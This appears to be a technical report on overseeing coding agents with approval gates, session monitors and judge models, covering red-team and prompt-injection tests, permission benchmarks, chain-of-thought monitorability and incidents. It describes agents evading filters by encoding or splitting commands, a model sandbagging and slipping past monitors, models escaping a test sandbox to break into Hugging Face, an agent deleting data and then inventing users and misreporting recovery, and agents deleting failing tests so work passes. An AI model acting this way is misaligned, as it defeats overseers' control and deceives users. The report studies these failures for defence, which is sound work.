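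Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises four design questions: what the monitor should see, what counts as authorization, where information may safely go, and when to step in. The last question matters when an agent prepares harm in one step and causes it in another. Suppose the shop's agent edits an automated build script so that it will later send a password to an outside server. The edit does no harm until the script runs, but by then no reviewer may be watching. Auto mode now blocks such a change when the agent tries to commit or push it, though this sometimes stops a change that nobody would have run.

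After Auto-review denies an action, the user can approve only that exact action, for one retry. The request then goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, but the reviewer can still deny it if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI's documentation is less clear about timeouts. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a prerelease version in which a timed-out review counted as a denial. OpenAI now tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Before relying on the gate, a company should disconnect the reviewer in a test environment and check whether any actions still run.

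Unlike auto mode, Auto-review wasn't the default in May 2026. According to OpenAI, the user was still the reviewer in Codex unless they selected Auto-review.

Neither company relies on its gate alone. OpenAI (2026) requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox and blocks certain websites outright, including one where people share text publicly. Fixed rules allow common harmless commands without review. After a security alert, a second model examines the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. When customers get too many routine requests, OpenAI advises them to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a scratch folder, rather than teach the reviewer to approve the requests.

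Some of Anthropic's customers still approve certain actions themselves. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Users at two other companies require the agent to get their approval before it communicates with other people.

### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare the two products in July 2026. The testers used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. An attack succeeded if it would have led to irreversible harm in real use, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Anthropic published these success rates:

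| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models with auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Full Access (no sandbox or review) | 19.03% |

In the second row, the Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it means about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, which leaves auto mode almost nothing to prevent. The test is therefore mainly evidence about the models rather than the gate, and Anthropic writes that readers should treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model.

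The test gives more evidence for Auto-review's effect, since successful attacks fell from 137 out of 720 with Full Access to 42 with Auto-review. But Full Access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the reviewer may account for only part of the drop.

The zero is also a less precise estimate than 720 independent attempts would give, because the testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times and runs of the same scenario are much alike. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the success rate on new scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as about 4%. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and it's hard to say which side this favoured. They also connected both agents to the browser through their own software, so they didn't test the protections in either company's browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the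 time Anthropic published the comparison.

Willison (2026), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, thought it plausible that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but asked for more independent confirmation of the zero result. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim of an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time.

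Apollo Research tested the classifier that approves actions by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and reports that its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set Apollo had withheld.

Both products have changed since these tests. Trajectory Labs tested Codex 0.144.5, and by 18 November the current version was 0.170.0, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Anthropic measured its two-stage error rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. In many sessions Anthropic's servers run the review, so the reviewer can change without the customer installing anything. Customers can turn off the server's review and, in recent versions, choose the classifier model. The shop should record which model reviewed its planted commands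 and rerun them whenever that model changes.

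## Where model approval fails on unclear permission and unchecked actions

Deleting the orders table is an easy case for an approval gate because nobody asked the agent to do it. Actions that go somewhat beyond the user's request are harder to judge. A gate also can't stop actions that aren't sent to it for approval.

### Mistaken consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined in auto mode, the classifier wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes proposed for the shared code). The classifier recognized the danger of a force-push but took the user's words as permission for one.

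A reviewer has to settle three separate questions about that command:

- Is it dangerous? Yes, because overwriting the history on the server can erase work that exists nowhere else.
- Did the user request it? Arguably. Developers often tidy a pull request by merging many small commits into one, and this usually ends in a force-push.
- Did the request cover its full effect? The words alone can't settle this. If only the user has worked on the branch, the command replaces her own commits, and she would probably be happy with that. If a colleague added a fix this morning, it erases his work too, and nothing she said permits that.

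The classifier treated a loosely related request as permission for everything the command would do. It can also treat a user's approval of one action as permission for the next similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. One likely reason is that the classifier doesn't read tool results, so it often can't tell whose commits are on the branch. A stricter instruction would block harmless force-pushes along with harmful ones.

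The gate can more easily catch an agent exceeding its permission when the request states a limit. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch. The classifier could compare the role with the words "read-only", but a request to "clean up" states no such limit.

When a gate wrongly infers consent, the mistake is hard to notice because the user gets no prompt and the agent reports success. An operator can check each destructive command the gate allowed by searching the session for a user message that names the affected object. If there is none, the gate allowed the command without explicit permission. The operator can also replay one command after different requests, such as "clean up the PR", "force-push my branch" and "leave the server alone". If the verdict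 never changes, it doesn't depend on what the user permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests gates and similar safeguards this way, with four authorization contexts for each of its 50 scenarios.

### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with AmPermBench, 128 prompts designed to make permission ambiguous. The prompts cover four routine jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files.

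Each task has 32 versions, which differ in how explicit the instruction is, how many objects it could refer to, and whether it concerns a test system or a shared production system. One of the most explicit instructions is "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", and a vague one is "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For every prompt, a fixed policy lists the objects the agent may change, based on ticket number, owner and environment. Next to these are objects with similar names that the agent must not change.

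The researchers ran each prompt once in an isolated container, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the policy allowed.

| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% |
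| 93 file edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% |

Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The classifier never checked 36.8% of all actions because they were edits to files inside the project. But it also allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check. If it had checked the edits too and caught the same share of the unsafe ones, the overall miss rate would still have been about 70%, so unclear permission was the bigger problem.

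The edits were dangerous because the project folder contained files that controlled the simulated systems, such as a list of running jobs. The agent edited that list because it couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, not because it was trying to evade the gate. The missing commands were a feature of the test environment, so the 36.8% figure is a poor guide to ordinary work.

Reviewing such edits afterwards with version control works for source code, but it may come too late for a file that a running program reads. If the online shop's server rereads a list of discount codes every minute, a bad edit reaches customers before anyone reviews it. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Claude Code version 2.1.288 still skipped the classifier for file operations it already allowed inside the working directory. An operator can find these edits in the debug log, where they appear as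 allowed with no call to the classifier.

Among the commands it checked, the classifier tended to flag those that deleted several branches but rarely flagged one that deleted a single branch belonging to someone else. It seems to have responded more to how many objects a command touched than to who owned them. The miss rate was 94.4% when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it described a wide range. This comparison is weak because the mix of jobs differed between the two groups. Ji and colleagues also write that the two confidence intervals don't overlap, but the intervals they print do (83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%).

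The gate also blocked permitted work, stopping 9.2% of safe actions on test systems and 34.8% on production systems. With auto mode on, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 when permission checks were off. Each prompt ran only once, so the four-task difference could easily be due to chance.

Another model, Claude Opus, labeled each action by comparing it with the policy, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But if the other labels are equally unreliable, about 30 of the 253 are in doubt, and the researchers didn't test how that would affect the result. Some disputes were about whether editing a control file is unsafe even when the user authorized the change to that object. A hint like "could use attention" also counts as permission under the policy but may not under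 auto mode's stricter instructions, so the classifier may have followed its instructions correctly in some of the 22 false positives.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict the 17% miss rate Anthropic reported. Anthropic's cases came from real sessions in which an agent happened to go too far, while AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden objects side by side. A company's miss rate will depend on which set of cases its work resembles.

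The test also covered auto mode as it was in April 2026. The classifier now receives information about unsaved work and push destinations, but this information wouldn't show who owns a job on a cluster.

### Agents that guess

The number of harmful actions that get through also depends on how many the agent attempts. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving several of the same researchers, measured these attempts with no gate in place. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, is built from 69 kinds of software operations task, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool.

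One cited case involves PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it deleted the company's production database and backups.

Each task has 32 versions, for 2,208 prompts in total. The versions differ only in how clearly the user states the intended action, how precisely she identifies its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. Five combinations of model and coding tool ran the prompts without asking for approval, and a program compared the state of the system before and after each run.

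The agents changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The abstract mistakenly gives the higher range as a share of all runs. The table shows how often an agent that acted did the right thing and nothing more.

| What varied | Clearest or safest version | Vaguest or riskiest version |
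|---|---|---|
| Target of the action | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Intended action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Reach of a mistake | 42.4% | 43.0% |

When the target was unclear, the agents usually picked a plausible object and acted on it. Even with the vaguest targets, they acted in 36% to 81% of runs. They were hardly more cautious when a mistake could spread, acting in 64.0% of those runs and in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained.

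Four of the five combinations used small models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini), so stronger models may do better. Each task has only one accepted solution, though agents may sometimes have found another defensible one. *AM-Bench* (2026) extends this kind of test to office work such as scheduling and reports by removing goals, context or constraints from complete tasks.

In UnderSpecBench, agents overstep most when the user hasn't identified the target. The benchmark didn't test a gate, but this suggests that a gate would have the most oversteps to catch in cases where it, like the agent, has little to compare the action with. Deleting the wrong branch looks much like deleting the right one. A gate's miss rate on typical traffic may therefore understate its miss rate on vague requests.

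The gate also has to catch unsafe actions on shared systems, because the agents lack caution there. In AmPermBench, auto mode was stricter on production systems but still missed 74.7% of the unsafe actions on them.

### Harm from acceptable steps

An approval gate evaluates one action at a time, but a series of actions may cause the damage. Suppose the shop's agent deletes twelve old branches from the shared server with twelve separate commands. The classifier might block a single command that deletes all twelve, yet allow each separate deletion because it looks precise and routine. The classifier receives the earlier tool calls, so it could detect the pattern, but each decision still applies only to the next command.

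*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) relays a Fortune report about an investor who was building a prototype with the coding agent of Replit, a software company. He had set limits for the agent and written the key ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 users to cover the damage, and wrongly told him that the data couldn't be recovered.

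Huang sees this as a chain of individually plausible operations, none of which triggered a hard stop. This explains the invented users better than the deletion. Adding users to a prototype's database is ordinary work, and a gate that didn't connect the command with the earlier loss would have little reason to refuse it. The deletion was harmful by itself, so a good gate should have caught it. Huang's essay relies on press coverage and doesn't include the agent's log, so it can't show how plausible the individual steps looked.

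In a long session, the gate can also stop enforcing a user's prohibition. Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. According to Anthropic, this can remove a message such as "don't push until I review", and the classifier then can't take that limit into account. Huang describes a similar failure in another agent, OpenClaw. A researcher at Meta had told it to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but its memory system dropped the instruction and the agent deleted emails in bulk.

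A list of approvals won't reveal this kind of harm, since every entry looks fine. The operator needs to compare the branches, records and access rights before and after the session, and check whether the user asked for the changes. Many similar actions on different objects are another warning sign.

The usual production statistics are less useful for finding wrongly approved actions. Trębacz and colleagues track how often Auto-review rejects requests, how often users override it and which commands it frequently flags. An override can reveal a false alarm, but a wrongly approved action produces neither a rejection nor an override.

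### Remedies and their costs

A company can change what users ask for, what reaches the reviewer, and what the agent can do. It can't rely only on giving the reviewer better instructions, especially since OpenAI's own testers misled Auto-review.

The easiest remedy is to name the object in the request. Instead of "clean up the old branches", the developer can list the branches and say whether she means the copies on her machine or those on the server. She then has to look up the names, which may be part of the work she wanted to hand over. UnderSpecBench suggests that naming the object leads to far fewer bad actions. It may not help the gate catch the remaining ones, since AmPermBench found no clear link between how explicit an instruction was and how often auto mode missed an unsafe action.

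The agent can also ask the developer which branches she means. If she picks three from its list, her answer gives the gate a specific permission to check against. The coding tool seems to affect how often agents ask. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but in 10.5% inside another tool, OpenCode. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier. Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but hardly more often when a mistake could do more damage, so the operator has to require a question before the most damaging actions.

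Claude Code has "ask" rules for this. According to Anthropic, they apply before the classifier and always prompt the user, even in auto mode. The shop could set one that covers every push to the server. Each rule brings back some of the prompts that people learn to click through, so the rules should cover only a few commands. They also don't suit overnight runs, when nobody is there to answer.

A deny rule is safer for actions that nobody should take through an agent. It blocks a matching command before the classifier receives it, and neither the classifier nor the user's messages can override it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that deny rules hold even in the mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic also notes that the program enforces deny rules, whereas an instruction in CLAUDE.md only influences what the agent tries to do.

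A deny rule is rigid, so a ban on force-pushing also stops the developer's agent from tidying a branch that only she uses. The rule may also miss another way to get the same result, just as the agents in AmPermBench edited a file when they couldn't find a command.

Restricted credentials limit an agent whichever route it takes. An agent whose account has no access to production can't delete the production database, even if the gate approves the command. Somebody has to create and maintain these accounts, and the agent will get stuck more often when it legitimately needs access. Credentials also can't separate what the user is allowed to do from what she asked for. An agent working through her account can delete a colleague's branch if she can, even if she didn't ask it to.

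The remaining option is to check more actions. Claude Code lets a company run its own check before a tool call, and *Shall We Approve?* uses this feature to replace the built-in gate with another reviewer. Sending every project edit to a reviewer would add delay, expense and false alarms. At the error rates in AmPermBench, checking the 93 edits would have blocked about 15 of the 51 unsafe ones and about 13 of the 42 safe ones.

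An easier way is to move the few files that control live systems out of the project folder, because auto mode checks edits elsewhere on the machine. The classifier may still allow a bad edit, so for a file that controls payments, the shop should remove the agent's write access and have a person make any changes.

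## Letting a model review whole sessions

A session monitor reads many actions together, so it can catch harm that no single action reveals. If the online shop's agent deletes twelve branches one by one, the monitor can compare the total with the request to "clean up the old branches" and flag any mismatch.

A monitor can also use evidence that a gate lacks. For example, the session can show that the agent rewrote a test after it failed, or listed a colleague's commits on a branch before deleting the branch. The monitor can also read the project edits that skip Claude Code's gate, and it has more time because the agent isn't waiting for its output. But a monitor doesn't block anything by itself, so unless a person or a program stops the agent in time, the company can only use the flag to find what it has to repair.

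### What to read, when, and for whom

The simplest monitor reads only the agent's tool calls and their results. A monitor that also reads the chain of thought can learn why the agent took an action. For example, if an agent deletes a failing test, the tool calls don't show whether it was cheating or removing an obsolete test. But the agent may have written in its chain of thought that deleting the test was the quickest way to make the suite pass.

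The same text can mislead the monitor, like the explanations that Anthropic withholds from its gate, and it can mislead people too. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the stated intent instead of evaluating the code independently. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the research organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, applied safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to coding agents inside an AI company.

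A company can limit this influence by having the monitor judge the actions before it reads the reasoning, and then allowing it to add flags but not remove them. The company then has to accept false alarms that an honest explanation would have cleared up. It also needs access to the reasoning, and not every developer gives customers the full text.

A monitor that reads a session during the run can get the run stopped, but it has to judge unfinished work and check the session again as it grows. Reading after the run takes less compute and lets the monitor see the whole session, including how it ended.

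Cost also limits how many sessions a monitor can read. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the bad sessions it reads, and the company can afford to have it read 10% of all sessions. If the company picks them at random, the monitor catches 8% of the bad sessions. Suppose also that sessions touching production systems make up 5% of all sessions but contain 60% of the bad ones. If the monitor reads all of those and a random 5% of the rest, it still reads about 10% of sessions but catches about 50% of the bad ones. If the company has guessed wrong and the production sessions contain no bad ones, the monitor catches only 4%, half as many as with random picks.

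According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has a model review almost all of its internal coding traffic, while Anthropic samples its internal traffic at different rates. At Anthropic, a second stage filters the flags and summarises those that remain, and people review roughly thirty summaries a week.

Someone also has to receive the flags. The developer who started the agent knows best what she asked for, but she may be reluctant to stop work she needs, or may have requested the harmful action herself. A security team can be more detached but has to find out what the task was. Whoever receives the flag must be able to stop the agent. Carlucci and colleagues searched AI companies' published safety frameworks and found none that names a person or team with the authority to pause or restrict a model already in internal use. Each company may well have such a person or team, but outsiders can't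 check.

### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

OpenAI described the monitoring of its internal coding agents in March 2026. Carlucci and colleagues used that description for their analysis, and their account of the system runs as follows:

1. The monitor, itself one of OpenAI's most capable reasoning models, receives the full session: messages, chain of thought, tool calls and their results.
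2. It covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The remainder is mostly in custom or local setups.
3. Review follows about 30 minutes after an interaction ends.
4. Flags of moderate severity go to the safety and security teams for investigation. There were approximately 1,000 of these in five months, or about seven a day.

The monitor flagged agents for trying to get around restrictions by encoding a command so that a filter wouldn't recognize it, splitting a command into pieces, or calling another copy of the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that its coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards and might try to change them.

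These figures describe how much the monitor reads and how much work it creates. They don't include its recall, because nobody knows how many bad sessions it passed. The 99.9% is also a share of coding traffic only, so agents doing other kinds of work can go unmonitored without lowering it.

Comparing the monitor's flags with problems that employees report gives a reliable estimate of recall only if the monitor catches the same share of reported and unreported problems. Suppose the monitor has found 50 real problems and employees have reported 20, 16 of which the monitor also found. The monitor caught 80% of the reported problems. If it caught 80% of all problems, there are about 62 in total, including about eight that neither the monitor nor employees have found.

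That calculation works only if the monitor and the employees miss problems independently. If there were another 40 problems that looked like ordinary work both in the record and to the people who use the result, the 50, the 20 and the 16 would stay the same, but the monitor's recall would be about 49%. Comparing two reviewers can't reveal what both of them missed, so the company has to plant problems itself or examine a random sample of unflagged sessions using evidence that neither reviewer had.

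In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a newer system that checks a session while it is still running. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

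OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers, though the figure varies widely. It can cover whole categories of work because a detector that uses little compute checks every token, and models that use more compute investigate only the suspicious cases. But as with Claude Code's two-stage gate, a case that the first stage misses never gets the more careful second review.

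### How much the chain of thought reveals

Reading the reasoning helps only if it contains traces of what the agent is doing. *Monitorability* is the degree to which a monitor can predict such things about an agent's behaviour from the evidence it has. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them. They use three kinds of test:

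- *Intervention tests* change something in the agent's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to the answer. The monitor has to detect from the reasoning that the hint changed the agent's behaviour.
- *Process tests* use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as mathematics problems that require certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the one the agent took.
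- *Outcome-property tests* use a property that the researchers can measure separately, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it from the agent's reasoning or actions.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues behind these evaluations, also proposes a new score, which OpenAI's charts label g-mean². In its usual form, g-mean² is recall multiplied by the share of good cases that the monitor correctly passes. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything has perfect recall but scores zero because it passes no good cases.

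In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final answers. Agents that reasoned longer were easier to monitor. Monitors also improved when they were allowed to reason longer themselves, and they improved faster when they could read the agent's reasoning. But monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model was telling people what they wanted to hear.

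OpenAI also trained a series of models of different sizes, the largest with about 100 times as much initial training compute as the smallest. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, the small model needed more computing power, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a *monitorability tax*. A company choosing between two equally able agents might therefore prefer the one that writes down more of its reasoning, at least for work with production systems.

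Another method is to question the agent afterwards. The researchers asked follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor both the agent's reply and its new reasoning. This improved detection, especially when the agent had reasoned little the first time. Detection improved less when the monitor received only the reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. The shop could save money by questioning the agent only after suspicious sessions.

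The December evaluation found no meaningful loss of monitorability from *reinforcement learning*, the training stage in which a model earns rewards for good results. But it covered only two large training runs, and OpenAI warned that larger ones might be different. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. This removes some of the reassurance offered by OpenAI's earlier article on that ability, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

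When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. But according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the system card, the safety documentation published with the model, also reports a decrease in monitorability on the standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as giving Astra significantly lower scores than Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor has the full context. Shorter reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation, and letting the monitor read the actions as well doesn't make up for the loss.

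OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because a model that needs to think at length still has to write its thoughts down. That is limited comfort for a company with live systems, because an agent needs hardly any reasoning to delete the orders table.

The drop also makes other monitoring results harder to interpret. In OpenAI's simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose each model misbehaves in 100 sessions, and the monitor catches 80 of Sol's but only 40 of Astra's because Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of the misbehaviour. Astra would then receive half as many flags without behaving any better. Astra probably does behave better, since OpenAI's other alignment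 evaluations also favour it, but the fall in flags can't establish this when the monitor's recall may have fallen too.

Written reasoning can become less informative for several reasons. A model may do more of its thinking internally before it writes each word, which OpenAI expected of larger models. Limits on the length of reasoning encourage a model to write less of it. If certain lines of reasoning tend to end in low-scoring answers, training may indirectly teach the model not to write them down. A model that can control its written reasoning may also leave out what a monitor would object to.

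A change in a model's design can make less of its reasoning visible. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers experts' alarm about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

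A company can check how much its monitor depends on the chain of thought by having it review the same sessions with and without that reasoning. If the monitor catches far fewer planted problems without it, the company should expect monitoring problems whenever it changes the agent's model. OpenAI has published data and code from its evaluation suite and added results for several older models to their system cards, so buyers can compare some models before choosing one.

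### When a flag arrives too late

Monitoring prevents harm only if someone stops the agent before it takes an irreversible step. The time between the first suspicious action and that step must be long enough for the monitor to raise a flag and for someone to read it, decide what to do, and stop the agent.

Suppose that at minute 0 the shop's agent opens a file containing a database password it doesn't need. It explores the customer database for 20 minutes, then starts copying 20,000 customer addresses to an outside website at 500 a minute. It finishes copying at minute 60, and the session ends at minute 180. The second row of the table uses the time limits in OpenAI's August system, assuming that the detectors react immediately but that the alert and the staff each take the full 30 minutes.

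| Monitoring arrangement | Alert | Agent stopped | Addresses leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 30 minutes after the session ends | Minute 210 | Too late, session over | 20,000 |
| Review during the run, then a staff decision | Minute 30 | Minute 60 | 20,000 |
| Review during the run, automatic pause on alert | Minute 30 | Minute 30 | 5,000 |
| Faster review during the run, automatic pause | Minute 10 | Minute 10 | 0 |

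Reviewing the session while it runs makes no difference here unless the shop also responds faster. An automatic pause at minute 30 saves three quarters of the addresses, but it will also interrupt harmless sessions. When bad sessions are rare, most of the interrupted sessions may be harmless.

If the agent instead deletes the orders table at minute 20, the deletion takes about a second, and only the arrangement in the last row prevents it. If the deletion is the agent's first suspicious action, none of the arrangements prevents it. To prevent damage that is both sudden and irreversible, the shop needs a gate or an account without permission to delete. Monitoring is more useful against harm that builds up slowly or needs preparation.

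The same timing problem arises when code enters a shared project. Carlucci and colleagues point out that someone may review and merge the agent's changes before the monitor's risk score arrives. A company could hold merges until the score is in, which would delay each change by about half an hour, given the lag OpenAI reported in March. Carlucci and colleagues add that a stop command can also come too late because the warning gets stuck in a queue or lost, or because the company takes too long to decide after receiving it. A test with a planted problem should therefore continue until somebody has stopped the agent.

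### When the agent changes but the monitor doesn't

A monitor can also start to fail when a company upgrades the agent's model. The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitor's instructions and alert thresholds still fit the old model. Carlucci and colleagues call this a *model swap discontinuity*. Suppose the shop's old agent usually said in its reasoning that it was about to skip a test, and the monitor learned to look for such statements. The monitor would miss a new agent that skips tests without saying so. It could also flag the new agent's harmless habits. The shop should run its planted cases with the new agent before switching, and should not read the first weeks of flags as a trend.

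Other changes are gradual. Carlucci and colleagues describe how permission exceptions pile up, code changes become too numerous for the staff to review, and someone removes monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. Each decision can be reasonable by itself, but all of them weaken oversight, often at the same time. Removing unused rules seems especially risky. A rule against deleting the backups should almost never be triggered, so a lack of alerts isn't evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

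As agents write more of the code, tests and documentation, their habits also become part of the baseline that later reviewers compare new work with. If an agent consistently fails to check refunds, the shop's tests will tend to omit them too.

The researchers worked from public documents and a simplified model of a company, so they identified ways oversight could fail but did not confirm that any of them occurs. Their account of gradual change also assumes that agents aren't trying to evade the monitor. To detect such change, they recommend that companies regularly report figures such as monitoring coverage, the time from alert to intervention, the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, and the number and age of permission exceptions.

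### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring wasn't running on those tests. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had focused this monitoring on internal coding rather than research work. A week earlier, it had written that it also focused on large reinforcement learning runs, because it considered these and internal deployments its highest-risk work. The two accounts differ slightly, but in both, OpenAI monitored where it expected the most risk, and the incident happened elsewhere. The 99.9% coverage figure could still have been accurate, because it applied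 only to coding traffic.

OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the team would have had ample time to act, since staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. But this is a company's judgment about its own product, made after it knew what to look for, and OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms the same system would have raised that week. An outside group could test the claim more convincingly by running an unchanging version of the monitor on records from many evaluations, including this one, without telling the people who handle the alerts which evaluation each record came from.

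Stored records were useful afterwards. When OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from an earlier training run of the model mainly responsible, it found that unauthorised probing of its infrastructure had become more common as the run went on. There was so much material that outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

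Paging the security team earlier might not have been enough. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a conventional security tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the run. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that an internal team had also seen agents accessing the internet without permission a month before that alert.

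Those staff had evidence of a problem and had to decide whether it justified a stop. OpenAI afterwards introduced a rule that the most serious alerts lead to a pause unless staff can show that the alert is false. It is also building software to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

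## Letting a model grade work and correct the agent

A session monitor checks for harm, but an agent can do no harm and still fail at its task. Suppose the online shop's agent reports that customers no longer get charged twice. Someone has to check whether that is true and, if it isn't, tell the agent what to change. When a judge model does this, what the agent does next depends on what the judge accepts.

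### Four uses of a grade

The simplest use is acceptance, where the shop merges the fix if it passes. The judge can also write a critique, which the agent uses to revise the fix until it passes. In *best-of-n selection*, the agent makes n attempts and the shop keeps the one with the highest score. Finally, the company that develops the agent's model can use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

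A flaw in the judge does more harm the harder selection or training pushes for high scores, because both favour the attempts the judge overrates. Suppose that in 1 attempt out of 100, the agent deletes the failing test instead of fixing the bug, and the judge gives these attempts top marks because all the remaining tests pass. A user who takes the agent's first attempt gets a fake fix 1% of the time. Taking the best of ten raises this to about 10%, and taking the best of 100 raises it to 63%, because one fake is enough to win. If the developer trains the model on these scores, fakes become more common with each update and may eventually make up most attempts.

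Repeated critique has a similar effect. Suppose a judge detects 12 of 20 bugs, and the agent fixes nine but rewrites the other three so that the judge no longer recognizes them. Eleven bugs remain, and the same judge finds none of them on a second run.

### What the judge looks at

A judge can compare the final state of the system with the request. When the answer is in a database or a file, an ordinary program can do this without a model. For example, the shop could search its payment records for two charges with the same order number. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a program and a model judge, both using the same checklist, with human graders on 120 finished computer tasks. The program matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the model on 95. Their rates of agreement with the human graders were much closer on single checklist items (97.3% and 92.2%), but a task has several items, and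 one mistake can change the verdict on the whole task. The program did better because it read the exact state of each application, while the model had to infer some of it from the screen.

A state check covers only what its author thought to test. The shop's program would pass an agent that stopped the double charges by switching off card payments. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites studies in which such checks credited agents that had broken the required procedure or returned nothing.

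A judge that reads the whole session record can detect that the agent switched off card payments. But the record is long, and it includes the agent's own account of what it did, which may be wrong.

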